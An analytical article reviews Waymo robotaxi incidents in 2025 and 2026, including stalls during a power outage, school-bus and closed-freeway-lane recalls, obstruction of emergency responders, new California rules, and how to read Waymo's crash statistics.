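On December 20, 2025, an outage cut power to about 130,000 PG&E customers in San Francisco. Waymo cars stopped in the streets, some at intersections, and the company suspended its service that evening. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) describes the cars as freezing in place en masse.

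Waymo gave its explanation three days later in *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. On the day of the outage, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but a spike in requests created a backlog that delayed answers and added to congestion. Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in groups.

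These cars detected that they were in difficulty, stopped and requested help, which is what engineers usually want from a fallback. The fallback failed because too many cars used it at once. The 7,000 successful crossings suggest that many of the checks were unnecessary, although they don't show how often cars would have been wrong to cross without asking. Waymo's remedy was to send its cars information about outages so that they could cross more decisively. The California Public Utilities Commission, which authorizes robotaxi passenger service, said it was looking into the stalled cars.

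### Stranded cars and emergency vehicles

A stopped car can also endanger people outside it. Maxwell's article summarizes a CNN investigation of hundreds of incidents involving Waymo cars. San Francisco officials told CNN that police officers are often called to help stalled robotaxis. City leaders in Austin said that Waymo cars had obstructed emergency operations, including the response to a mass shooting in March 2026. In Atlanta, one car sat in floodwater for nearly an hour before someone could reach it, according to Carscoops' *Waymo’s Self-Driving Brain Can’t Spot A Closed Freeway*.

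Waymo told CNN that such incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides and that it had cut its own emergency calls about passengers by more than half. Some of those calls were about riders who had fallen asleep and wouldn't get out, which no perception monitor would have prevented.

In July 2026, NHTSA warned of a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders. California had already approved new rules in April, which California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) calls a comprehensive update. Police can now cite the companies for their cars' traffic violations. According to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, companies must also respond to calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. Officials can electronically ask a company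 to direct its cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes.

The 30-second limit applies to calls from officials, not to requests from cars. In the hypothetical power cut, a company could answer the fire department immediately while 300 cars each waited almost 4 minutes. To clear the area, the company would need cars that can follow a general order to leave without asking a remote assistant at every intersection.

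Tsipursky (2026), in *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, argues that regulators should know what remote assistants can authorize, how companies log the assistants' actions, and how quickly someone can withdraw the assistants' authority. This seems reasonable after the Austin school bus case, where one wrong answer from a remote assistant was enough to send a car past the bus.

### Cars that stopped and cars that drove on

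Adding assistants helps only with cars that ask. Many of Waymo's recent problems involved cars that kept driving, some of which had recognized the difficulty:

| Event | Did the car recognize the difficulty? | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Dark signals, December 2025 | Yes | Stopped and asked |
| School buses, September to November 2025 | Yes | Slowed or stopped, then drove on too soon |
| Floodwater, April 2026 | Yes | Slowed, then drove in |
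| Freeway ramp closures, April 2026 | No | Drove into construction zones |
| Closed freeway lanes, May 2026 | No, or it gave other hazards priority | Drove between the cones |
| Closed freeway lanes, October and November 2026 | Not properly | Drove on |
| Police traffic break, November 2026 | Unclear | Tried to pass |
| Officer directing traffic, recalled in November 2026 | Yes, until something blocked its view | Moved, and a collision followed |

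In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributed the school bus cases to an August 2025 release that changed how its software predicted other road users' intentions. Waymo's cars are designed to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. After the release, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing. Waymo found the first known case through its own fleet monitoring, and linked 12 citations but no collisions to the problem. It finished updating the cars on November 17, 2025.

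The fix may not have been enough. A year later, NHTSA opened a query into whether it had worked. Most of the violations NHTSA was examining happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

The officer case resembles the one in which a simulated deer left the radar's view. The car followed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily hid the officer. A car should treat an instruction to stay stopped as in force until it has positive evidence that the instruction has ended. Claims Journal reports that Waymo completed an update for this problem on November 6, 2026.

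The police traffic break is harder to classify. In this maneuver, officers weave across all the lanes with their lights on to slow the traffic behind them. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, points out that an unfamiliar driver may not know what it means either, but would normally stay behind the police car. The Waymo car tried to go around, briefly using the shoulder, until an officer blocked it. It may have detected the police vehicles correctly but misunderstood what they were doing, in which case there was no perception error for a monitor to detect.

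### The November 2026 freeway restriction and recall

As part of its construction-zone recall in the summer of 2026, Waymo made more remote assistance available to cars that entered these zones on freeways. Waymo told NHTSA that it began to resume freeway driving on June 25. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) dates the return to late July, so the service may have come back in stages.

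*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times between October 1 and November 6. On November 6, Waymo updated its software to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes, but on November 9 three more cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates a three-car incident on Route 101 to November 5, before the update. If this is the same incident, the new software failed to prevent it only if the later date is right. That date comes from Waymo's recall filing and is probably more reliable.

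California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways on November 11. A spokesperson told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*) that the entries had continued despite the restrictions and fixes that followed the May incidents. To get the restriction lifted, Waymo has to show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets too. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas where it had offered them.

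On November 19, Waymo filed a recall of 4,488 cars. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, quotes the filing's description of cars "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. As of late November, Waymo had no permanent remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways. Like the first remedy for flooding, keeping them off freeways is crude, but it protects against silent failures because it doesn't depend on a car recognizing the closure.

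A fleet could use a narrower version. Seven cars entered construction lanes on one day in May, and three did so on November 9. Because a car that fails to recognize a closure can't warn the others, software could do so by comparing the whole fleet's movements with road-closure notices. After the first entry, the company could close that stretch to every other car until a person had reviewed the video.

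### Waymo's safety record

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. It claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and Potter also cites its claim of 82% fewer injury-causing crashes. Tsipursky cites an independent IIHS study that found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes. The incidents above don't negate these large differences, but crash statistics omit blocked ambulances, illegally passed school buses and near misses with road workers.

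Dividing incidents by trips can also mislead. Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week, so the 11 closed-lane entries between October 1 and November 9 amount to about one in 260,000 trips, but most of those trips never came near a closed freeway lane. The useful figure for judging the danger to road workers is how often the cars entered a closed lane when they encountered one.
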